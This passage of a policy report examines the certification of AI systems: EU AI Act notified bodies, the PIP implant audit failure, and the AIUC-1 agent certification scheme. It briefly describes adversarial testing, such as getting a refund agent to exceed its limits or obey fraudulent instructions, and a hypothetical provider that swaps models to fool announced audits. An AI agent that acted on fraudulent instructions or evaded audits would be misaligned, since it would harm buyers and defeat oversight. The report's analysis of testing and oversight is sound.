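The amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shorten the path to designation. A certifier that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law in Section A can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law provides for this. A body with designations under several of these laws applies only once under the AI Act. The authority responsible for the product law also handles the single application, unless the member state appoints another authority. This reduces duplicate paperwork, but it also means that officials whose experience is in lifts or pressure vessels may have to judge whether a certifier understands machine learning.

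The new Annex XIV makes that judgment more specific by classifying AI systems by code, and the codes set the scope of each designation. One group of codes refers to the product laws and another to three kinds of biometric system. A third describes the technology, with separate codes for systems that process text, images and other kinds of data. A notified body for the stadium system would need AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for images and video.

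Agents come under AIH 0401, which covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This wording is awkward because most current agents are built on general-purpose models, and systems built on such models already have a code, AIH 0301. Neither the Act nor the amendments define agentic AI. A careful authority would want evidence that a body is competent in both codes before letting it assess the insulin agent, and a buyer can check whether the body's designation includes both.

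Bodies already designated under a product law in Section A may assess AI systems in the products they cover before they obtain a designation under the AI Act. They may do so only if their existing authority has already checked their independence, integrity and competence against four paragraphs of Article 31. One of those paragraphs requires staff with knowledge of the relevant types of AI. A body designated years ago for mechanical devices may find it hard to show that anyone checked its staff for this knowledge.

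These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but Article 43 gives only the application deadline. It does not make clear whether a body that applied in time may keep assessing while it waits for a decision. If not, the interim power would end more than six months before the requirements for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, and would help only manufacturers who want an assessment before they are obliged to have one.

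### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Under the amended Article 75, it also supervises most AI systems built on such a model by the model's developer or another company in the same group, as well as AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

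When a system of this kind is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly but can no longer choose it freely.

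Few systems will follow this route. The AI Office's responsibility for systems built on a developer's own model does not cover regulated products such as the insulin pump. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need a notified body. A likely case would be an AI company that sells an emotion recognition service built on its own model. If the same company sold a hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise the agent, but the company would still carry out the assessment itself.

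General-purpose models do not themselves need a certificate. The procedures in Article 43 apply to high-risk AI systems, and Annex XIV has no code under which a notified body could assess a model on its own. A vendor that says its agent runs on an "EU-certified model" is therefore mistaken about the law. The Commission supervises model developers directly. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, but the European Union notes that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity.

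### How far the system has got

No provider needs a notified body under the AI Act before 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A buyer in 2028 may therefore be offered a high-risk system that has never been assessed under the Act. Vendors of agents tend to make large changes often, so their exemption may not last long.

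The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to appoint their authorities. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted only nine countries that had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Another 12 had appointed one of the two, announced their plans or drafted a law, and six had appointed neither. The 12 included Germany, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. A certifier has to apply in its own country, so a slow government can hold back a competent applicant. Germany has reduced the problem by letting the authorities that already handle medical devices, radio equipment and other products take on the AI work.

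Countries have also organised the task differently, with five notifying authorities in Slovenia and one in Denmark. Hungary gave the job to its national accreditation body, which saves a step but means one organisation may both accredit a certifier and decide whether to designate it.

According to *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025), Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in October 2025 that a lack of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Team-NB had an interest in giving this warning, because its members would benefit from easier designation, but lawmakers acted on much the same concern when they created the single application and the interim power.

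*Article 35* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to give each notified body one identification number and to keep a public list of the bodies designated under the Act, with the activities each may perform. The Commission publishes such lists in a database called NANDO. A body keeps the same number under every law, so the number beside a CE mark does not prove that the body may assess AI. The buyer has to find the body's entry for the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and compare the codes listed there with the system on offer. A body relying on the interim power will have an entry only under its product law, so the buyer should ask it for evidence that its authority has checked its competence in AI.

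## What the PIP breast implants showed about notified bodies

An entry in the Commission's database shows that a notified body is allowed to assess a product, but not how thoroughly it does so. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland was a notified body throughout the years when the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. A buyer who looked up the number beside PIP's CE mark would have found nothing wrong.

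### A certified design and a different product

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times, most recently in December 2007, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so a notified body also had to examine the design of each model. PIP submitted the file on its silicone implants on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified the design 19 days later.

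The design TÜV had certified specified a gel from the American supplier NuSil, but by then PIP had been putting a different gel into many of its implants for more than a year. Investigators later dated the switch to October 2002. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, an article in a French newspaper for doctors, describes the substitute as a home-made gel that PIP used to save money.

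PIP used a procedure called full quality assurance, in which the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the design file and returns periodically for surveillance. The rules allowed TÜV to arrive unannounced and to test products but did not always require it to do either, so an auditor could complete the procedure without cutting open an implant.

### What the auditors could have noticed

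TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never ordered an inspection of the implants in those years, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks over a slightly longer period, ending in January 2010, and reports that none found a breach of the rules.

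The warnings gave PIP time to prepare. French courts found that its employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming. PIP also deleted purchases of that gel from its computer records, but it kept the records for the approved gel. These showed that purchases had fallen sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years together.

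Auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. They had examined PIP's purchasing department in audits from November 2004 onwards. The French judges concluded that the mismatch was obvious and should have prompted an unannounced visit, which would have uncovered the gel. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much it had delivered.

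TÜV argued that this comparison was difficult. An auditor would have had to separate orders for one gel from orders for many other materials, including other NuSil silicones, work out how many implants of the relevant type PIP had made, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. It thought auditors who work from samples need to do this only when they already have grounds for suspicion. That might excuse missing a 20% shortfall, but it is a poor explanation for missing a full year without purchases, especially when purchases had been falling for two years and PIP was unlikely to have much stock left.

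A second judgment from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), also refers to serious and recurring departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, incident reporting and complaint handling. At one point the auditors could not check a complaints database that PIP had set up in 2006. They still played down what they found and recommended that TÜV keep the certification in place.

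Most of these auditors worked for TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, which carried out the audits as a subcontractor. The subsidiary had dealt with PIP since 1997, had grown steadily closer to the company, and set the fee that the notified body charged. The later section on who pays the certifier discusses this kind of relationship.

TÜV replied that PIP had corrected the faults the auditors recorded. It also said that the reported rupture rate for PIP's implants, about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, was in line with other manufacturers' rates until the end of 2009. If those figures are right, patients' complaints gave little warning during most of the fraud, and checking the purchasing records was the best chance of stopping it early.

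The French medical safety agency, then called AFSSAPS, inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. A criminal court convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of offences that included defrauding TÜV, and in 2016 an appeal court upheld his four-year prison sentence and €75,000 fine.

### How many women

The most common estimate is that 400,000 women worldwide, mainly in Latin America, received PIP implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin gives that figure and says PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010. Two implants each would mean up to half a million women, but some implants probably replaced earlier ones, and the sales count starts before the fraud. An earlier article in the same newspaper, *Prothèses PIP*, put the number of women at 300,000. Both worldwide estimates are rough.

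The French figures are firmer. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 of them had them removed, the latter figure according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's 2018 report *Prothèses PIP*. Many did so as a precaution, on the health ministry's advice, because the gel could irritate tissue and the implants tended to rupture early. By 2015 the authorities had recorded problems such as ruptures, leaks or inflammation in about 7,500 French women.

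### What the EU court decided in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered that PIP was not using the approved silicone if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices.

Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV's contract was with PIP, and that certification was meant to get products onto the market, not to protect patients. It also found that TÜV was not at fault, because regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing seemed suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive on medical devices required.

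In case C-219/15, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had to be alert and, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, take every step necessary to meet its obligations. It had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine business records. The court rejected several parties' argument that all these powers were optional, because a notified body could not do its job if it were free to ignore evidence of possible non-compliance.

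The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect patients. However, this did not give patients a right to damages under EU law. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance but did not specify when an injured person could claim on it. Each member state therefore decides when a certifier is liable, as long as its rules treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and do not make them impossible in practice.

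Under the ruling, a certifier must act on evidence but need not look for it, so a certifier that looks less has less evidence it must act on. The general duty of diligence limits this problem, but how much depends on whether national judges consider only what the auditors noticed or also evidence they had but missed.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* examines the judgment's implications for private certification across EU law, including medical devices. The AI Act likewise requires notified bodies to carry insurance without stating when someone harmed by an AI system can sue them.

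### The courts in Germany and France

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017 because the lower courts had found no signs that should have made TÜV suspicious. But in February 2020, in a health insurer's case over the cost of removing implants, the court held that the rules on notified bodies are meant to protect patients, so a body that negligently breaks them can be liable. It sent that case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg without deciding whether TÜV was at fault.

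French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was at fault. The commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in November 2013 and awarded 1,700 women an initial €3,000 each. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in July 2015, finding that it had met its obligations as a certifier. In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned that decision and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021, summary of judgment).

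In February 2021 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in another case, which involved more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Reuters' *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021) reported that the Paris court also found TÜV negligent that May, in a case that 2,700 women had brought. But the court held TÜV liable only from 1 September 2006, when it thought the warning signs had become strong enough to require a surprise visit.

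On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of fault against TÜV and its French subsidiary final. It overturned parts of the Aix and Paris judgments because the start dates they set for TÜV's liability did not fit the facts. The Aix court had made TÜV pay for implants sold since April 2001, more than a year before the fraud began. The Paris court had held TÜV liable only from 2006, although it accepted that PIP had bought no approved gel in 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon, together with the claims of more than 200 women in Sweden whom the appeal court in Versailles had turned away.

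The Cour de cassation has since repeated, in rulings of January and June 2024, that the certifier can be liable for not making inspections that could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still relies on the same two rulings.

Differences in the evidence partly explain why the German and French courts disagreed. The German judges worked on the basis that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records and so had seen nothing suspicious in them. The French judges had testimony from a criminal investigation that auditors did check purchasing, and they treated the missing purchases as evidence that was in the auditors' hands, whether or not anyone had understood it.

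Women outside the EU can also claim compensation. TÜV had argued that a CE mark only allows a product to circulate in Europe, and that authorities in countries such as Colombia made their own decisions. The Cour de cassation accepted the Paris court's view that the mark also inspires confidence abroad. A certifier may therefore owe compensation to people in countries where its certificate has no legal force.

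In a separate group of cases, the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). One French lawyer represents about 15,000 victims. If they all received that average, TÜV would owe them about €250 million, but awards depend on each woman's injuries and these 13 may not be typical.

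TÜV has maintained throughout that it was a victim of the fraud. After the 2023 judgments, its lawyer, Christelle Coslin, complained that PIP was "the great absentee" from the proceedings. She said PIP had committed the deception, while TÜV had only validated its industrial procedures. Mas's conviction supports her claim about PIP. But a court can fault a manufacturer for deceiving its auditor and also fault the auditor for being easy to deceive. The Grenfell inquiry came to a similar conclusion about Arconic and the British Board of Agrément.

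### Stricter rules and fewer certifiers

In September 2013, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit device manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, test samples, and compare purchases of critical materials with the number of finished products. The recommendation created no new legal obligation. That month the Commission also adopted a binding regulation that introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help a national authority examine a certifier that wants to become a notified body for devices.

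The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made most of the recommendation compulsory, including unannounced audits, although the minimum was now one every five years. During these audits, the notified body must test a sample of the devices or take one from the production line. For the riskiest devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the output. A lead auditor should normally not work on the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

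The PIP fraud lasted more than seven years, so under these rules the notified body would normally have made at least one surprise visit during that time. A comparison of quantities at the end of 2004 would have caught the fraud sooner.

They also reduced the number of certifiers. About 80 notified bodies were certifying medical devices when the scandal broke. Only about 20 had a designation under the new Regulation when it began to apply in May 2021, and the number did not reach 50 until about 2024. Some of the bodies that disappeared were probably no loss, but the Regulation also required new certificates for devices already on sale, so the work grew just as the number of bodies able to do it shrank. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates.

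Lawmakers responded by extending the transition several times. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*, a law firm's commentary, attributes the extensions to bottlenecks at the notified bodies. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* says manufacturers had also prepared too slowly. The deadlines for older devices are now the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. Many devices stayed on the market with certificates from the old system because the new one was too demanding for the available certifiers.

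The Commission now wants to relax some of the rules. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* reports that it has proposed fully reassessing notified bodies after five years instead of three. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) describes a larger proposal of December 2025, which would allow more remote audits and less frequent surveillance, and would permit unannounced audits only for a specific cause. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, notes complaints that some routine sampling of technical files added work without obviously improving safety.

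Manufacturers support the 2025 proposal. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), says that notified bodies could concentrate on companies whose record or products give grounds for concern. The notified bodies object, and in July 2026 they wrote an open letter warning that the plan would largely abolish unannounced audits, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies. The association's director, Joachim Bühler, said that defects would often come to light only after someone became suspicious or suffered harm. The association also says that the plan endangers the notified bodies' finances, which gives them a financial interest in opposing it.

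Still, PIP is a good argument for their side. If a surprise visit requires a cause, somebody has to recognise that cause, and TÜV's auditors did not, even though the purchasing records were available to them. The manufacturers' case is stronger for the rest of the package, since fewer routine file reviews could free staff for visits. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal when it voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. The reform is not yet law.

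### What the AI Act took over and what it left out

The AI Act dates from 2024, long after the PIP scandal, but its Annex VII procedure includes only some of the reforms that followed the scandal. It requires periodic audits of the provider's quality management system and gives the notified body access to the places where the provider designs, develops and tests the system. Notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they refuse, suspend or withdraw, which makes it harder for a rejected provider to find a more lenient body.

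| Repair | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Regular surveillance audits | At least once every 12 months | "Periodic", with no minimum frequency |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Not mentioned |
| Product tests during surveillance | Required at unannounced audits | Allowed |
| Comparison of materials bought with products made | Required for the riskiest devices, where appropriate | No equivalent |
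| Rotation of lead auditors | Normally after three years | Not mentioned |
| Joint assessment of new notified bodies | Required | None; other member states can object to a notification |

The omissions matter most for biometric systems, such as the stadium camera system described earlier, because no other product law fills the gap. The agent in an insulin pump is better covered, since the pump's manufacturer must also follow the device rules. That protection would weaken if lawmakers restricted unannounced audits of devices. The Commission also wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act, but Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, reports that the Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026. In December the TÜV-Verband was still warning about exemptions from the AI Act in the device reform.

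Public authorities can make up for part of what Annex VII leaves out. Market surveillance authorities may inspect a provider without notice, and a state agency caught PIP. But an authority has to choose a few providers to inspect, while a notified body visits all its clients.

An AI provider could do what PIP did with much less effort. Suppose a notified body has certified a system built on an expensive model, and the provider then moves most of its customers to a cheaper one. The provider has no barrels to hide and can switch back the evening before an announced audit. An auditor could catch this as TÜV might have caught PIP, by comparing the model supplier's invoices with the number of requests the system handled. If the provider runs its own models, there may be no such invoices, and the auditor would have to test the live service unannounced, from an account the provider does not recognise.

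## Agent certifiers that approve their own auditors

If a vendor moves its agent to a cheaper model after an audit, the change may go undetected until someone tests the agent again. AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for AI agents, requires tests at least every three months. A change made at a random time would therefore go untested for about six weeks on average, compared with six months under annual testing. The testers also try to make the agent misbehave, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor need not do. The scheme's weakness is that one start-up, AIUC, writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and decides who may audit.

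AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the company's plan to combine a standard, audits and insurance in one business. By September 2026 it had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

### What an agent has to pass

AIUC included the full July 2026 release of its rules with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The release has 51 requirements in force across six domains.

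| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

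AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor would have to show that it restricts the agent's tools, caps its transactions and logs each action. A tester would then try to get the agent to exceed those limits. Six of the 51 requirements call for outside experts to run such tests at least quarterly, covering hostile inputs, harmful answers, off-topic answers, invented facts, misuse of tools and any other risks specific to the agent.

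Many of the other requirements concern policies, plans and records. A vendor can meet both requirements in the society domain if it chooses to "implement or document" guardrails. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, because documents alone can satisfy some requirements there.

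Several protections that a buyer might take for granted are optional, including flagging risky outputs for human review and letting users pause or stop the agent. Human approval before the agent uses a sensitive tool is a supplementary control. Yet *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, lists weak escalation controls among the common risks of such agents. A buyer who expects a certified refund agent to pass difficult cases to a person should check whether the vendor chose to be assessed on that.

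AIUC revises its rules every quarter, so it can respond to new kinds of attack much faster than ISO can. But two certificates issued six months apart may be based on different rules, so the buyer needs to know which version the auditors used.

### From scoping to the certificate

The vendor first decides which agent to submit. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), written by a manager at the first audit firm AIUC approved, says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. That is sensible, but the choice is still the vendor's. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what counts as one and which tools and data to include. AIUC did offer a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. A shop with one agent that issues refunds and another that answers questions about opening hours could have only the second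 certified and put the badge on its home page.

The rest usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies and safeguards with the requirements and help the vendor close the gaps. AIUC then tests the agent with what Schellman (2026) describes as thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. After that, the audit firm examines the evidence, which includes production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an American accounting and advisory firm. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. The auditors return each year, and AIUC repeats its tests each quarter.

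The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. They should also ask whether the vendor could recognise the testers' account, because, according to Schellman, AIUC and the vendor set up the technical environment together at the start.

Even an honest test covers only the agent as the vendor configured it. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has set up and controlled the agent properly. A bank that connects a certified agent to its payment system therefore has to test that connection itself.

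### How AIUC approves auditors

AIUC calls its approval of an audit firm "accreditation", but an accreditation body in ISO's sense does not certify anyone itself. AIUC does, so the firms have a scheme owner's approval.

Schellman received AIUC's approval in February 2026. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, announced provisional approval on 13 May. Sensiba also has provisional approval, and names BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other firms in the programme. Provisional approval means a witness audit has begun, and full approval follows when the firm completes that audit to AIUC's standards. A vendor that hires a provisional firm may therefore be the client used to test the firm. Buyers should ask whether the auditor had full approval when it signed its report.

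They should also check that the firm is on AIUC's public list of auditors. For example, BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises a service that combines hostile testing with an audit, but BSI is not among the firms Sensiba names. It may have joined the programme later.

AIUC has one advantage over ANAB, whose assessors only watch an audit. Because AIUC has already tested the agent, it should notice if the auditor's report describes a safeguard that AIUC's testers got past. But no outside body examines how AIUC approves auditors, and AIUC has a commercial reason to approve plenty, since it can't sell many certificates without firms to do the audits.

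Several of these firms are accredited for other work. According to Sensiba, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. Schellman received that first accreditation. Including these two, at least 14 certifiers are accredited for the standard. Both firms mention their ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in the same announcements as their AIUC-1 approval, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that ANAB also backs the AIUC-1 approval.

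ANAB has examined how the firms audit AI management systems, but their AIUC-1 work falls outside that scope, so its assessors have no routine reason to open an AIUC-1 file or attend an AIUC-1 audit. An accreditation body can widen its programme. NABCB, the Indian accreditation body, accepts other standards alongside ISO/IEC 42001 if they meet its recognition policy. But somebody would first have to propose AIUC-1, and accreditation for management systems does not cover product testing, which is most of what makes AIUC-1 useful. A buyer can check whether a firm's accreditation covers AIUC-1 by looking for it on the firm's accreditation schedule.

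The rules on consulting are also uneven. According to a consultancy's AWS marketplace listing, the firm that audits a client under AIUC-1 may not also prepare that client for the audit. Sensiba recommends starting with a gap assessment and directs readers to its own services, but says elsewhere that clients work with their auditor throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps. An auditor may identify gaps, but according to Schellman, AIUC also helps clients fix them and then decides whether those clients pass.

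Some outside oversight may be coming. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). If accountants sign these reports under the AICPA's professional standards, peer reviewers and state boards could examine the accountants' work, but not necessarily AIUC's tests or decisions. The AICPA would also be a partner in the product whose auditors it oversees.

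### Too many roles for one company

Zeltser regards AIUC's combination of roles as the most serious question about AIUC-1. AIUC writes the requirements, approves the auditors, tests the agent, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. The vendor chooses the agent and picks its auditor from AIUC's list. Zeltser also cites Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it with the way bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them before 2008.

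Suppose a refund agent obeys fraudulent instructions in 3 of 1,000 tests. Someone has to decide whether that is good enough. AIUC wrote the rule, helped the vendor fix earlier faults and stands to earn money from the certificate and perhaps from an insurance policy. If it refuses to certify the agent, it loses a client. The audit firm might object, but the vendor hired it and it needs AIUC's approval to keep doing these audits. The buyer, who has the most reason to want a strict answer, takes no part in the decision.

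AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC as well as to its competitors. If AIUC's tests miss an attack, every agent it has certified may be vulnerable to that attack.

Buyers have some influence on the rules. A group of security leaders from large companies advises on the standard, and its membership grew from more than 60 in Schellman's February announcement to more than 250 in Sensiba's. Buyers have good reason to ask for strict requirements, but helping to write a requirement does not let them see how AIUC applied it to a particular vendor.

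The market is also small enough for its members to depend on one another. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced in May that its agents had been certified and that its platform supports AIUC-1 audits, so an audit firm can use a certified vendor's product to audit another vendor. In the same announcement, Schellman's chief executive praised the rigour of Fieldguide's testing. An auditor may find it awkward to report a fault in software it uses every day, though none of this suggests that anybody did careless work.

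### Who carries the loss

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC directly bears the loss if a certified agent causes damage. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and expects agents that pass to get better terms, as drivers do for cars with airbags. The argument is sound for an insurer that pays claims with its own money, because a lenient test would cost it more in claims than it earned in fees.

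However, outside insurers seem to carry much of the risk. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, a report in the insurance press, cites AIUC's statement that such insurers back its policies, which cover up to $50 million in losses. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable, whose agents write software, became the first certified coding platform in August 2026. Its certification came with underwriting from Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors take on risks. Those investors would pay the claims, and AIUC would share in the loss only as far as its contracts with them require.

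The size of that share matters a great deal. Suppose a weak agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an insured loss of $10 million, an expected loss of $200,000 a year, and AIUC earns $70,000 a year from certifying and insuring the agent.

| Share of losses AIUC bears | Expected cost to AIUC | Result of approving the weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200,000 | Loses $130,000 a year |
| 35% | $70,000 | Breaks even |
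| 10% | $20,000 | Gains $50,000 a year |
| 0% | $0 | Gains $70,000 a year |

The figures are invented, and they leave out the harm to AIUC's reputation. A run of bad claims could lead insurers to drop AIUC, which might ruin it. But claims can take years to arrive, while a young company needs clients now. So the strength of the founders' reply depends on the share of losses AIUC keeps, and buyers should ask what that share is.

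The outside insurers may be a better safeguard than AIUC's own stake. They have money at risk, and they can ask for test results for every agent they cover. But they have little past data on losses from agents, so they may have to rely on AIUC's tests to set their prices. If they lose confidence in the tests, they can lower the coverage limit or exclude certain losses, which protects them without making any agent safer.

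Some losses will fall outside the policies. Neely describes AIUC's premise as a $20 coding agent that can cause $200 million of damage. A $50 million policy would leave three quarters of that uninsured. An insurer also pays nothing for harm that nobody claims for. A leaked customer database will soon lead to legal claims, but an applicant whom a hiring agent wrongly rejects may never know. Insurers therefore have the strongest financial incentive to prevent sudden, expensive and traceable accidents. Neely suggests that company directors ask who underwrites their AI vendors and what the policy excludes, which are good questions for any buyer.

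Kvist also pointed to the history of car safety, telling Goldman that independent bodies do the crash testing, "not Toyota". The comparison does little to help AIUC's case. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, buys most of the cars it crashes from dealers, so manufacturers cannot specially prepare those cars. AIUC's clients, by contrast, choose the agent and pay for its assessment. Goldman's article also cites Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of the insurance industry to test electrical goods. Insurers helped fund that laboratory, but it did not sell their policies.

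### Other schemes for AI products

The Cloud Security Alliance runs a programme called STAR for AI. At the first level, a company publishes its answers to a questionnaire about its controls, and at the second it adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That certificate can come from a certifier approved by a proper accreditation body, but the second level doesn't require a test of an agent.

Since June 2026, companies in the alliance's public register have also been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The mark makes certified companies easier to find, but it adds little independent evidence, because the alliance relies on AIUC's certificate and is one of the technical contributors to AIUC-1. The alliance also describes the mark as a way to identify trustworthy providers, although the certificate covers particular agents, so the shop with the certified opening-hours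 agent would look just as good in such a register as one that had certified everything it sells.

IEEE, the engineers' association, offers CertifAIEd, an ethics certification for AI products that covers areas such as transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. IEEE trains and authorises the assessors and awards the mark, so it too approves the people whose work it relies on. The criteria are better suited to a system that ranks job applicants than to one that might be tricked into sending money to a fraudster. A vendor of hiring software could reasonably want both an ethics assessment and a security assessment.

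Singapore's AI Verify began in 2022 as a set of tests that companies can run on their own systems, so the result is a first-party assessment. South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association has certified the trustworthiness of AI products since 2023. In both cases, a foreign buyer would still need to find out who, if anyone, has examined the assessors for that work.

The parts for an accredited scheme already exist. The Canadian pilot reviewed AI products along the lines of ISO/IEC 17065, and ISO and IEC began work on ISO/IEC 42007 to guide people who design assessment schemes for AI systems. UL Solutions, the commercial descendant of Underwriters Laboratories, has long certified products under accreditation. But accreditation to certify products such as kettles does not cover agents, and neither does accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.

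### What accreditation would change

The schemes fit the standards for accreditation bodies (ISO/IEC 17011) and product certifiers (ISO/IEC 17065) as follows.

| Scheme | ISO/IEC 17011: who approves the assessors? | ISO/IEC 17065: does it certify products properly? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Does not fit: AIUC approves the auditors and also certifies | Could fit: AIUC tests the agent, but it also helps clients to pass | AIUC stops preparing clients, and an accreditation body examines the certifier |
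| STAR for AI, first level | Does not apply: companies assess themselves | Does not fit | An outside certifier examines the product |
| STAR for AI, second level | Fits, if the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 | Does not fit: the certificate covers a management system | The programme adds an assessment of the product |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Does not fit: IEEE authorises assessors and awards the mark | Could fit: assessors examine the product | An accreditation body examines IEEE's certification work, with CertifAIEd in the scope |

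One of AIUC's two options is to apply for accreditation as a product certifier. An accreditation body would then examine its tests, files and decisions. The audit firms would count as outside evaluators working for AIUC, and approving them would be part of its normal job, because a certifier has to check the people it relies on. A vendor could no longer hire whichever approved firm it liked, since AIUC would need its own contract with the firm. AIUC would also have to stop fixing clients' compliance gaps, meet the laboratory standard in its testing and leave each decision to someone who took no part in the evaluation. ISO/IEC 17065 also requires a certifier to identify and deal with threats to its impartiality. The standard does not single out insurance, but a share in the sale of policies is plainly such a threat.

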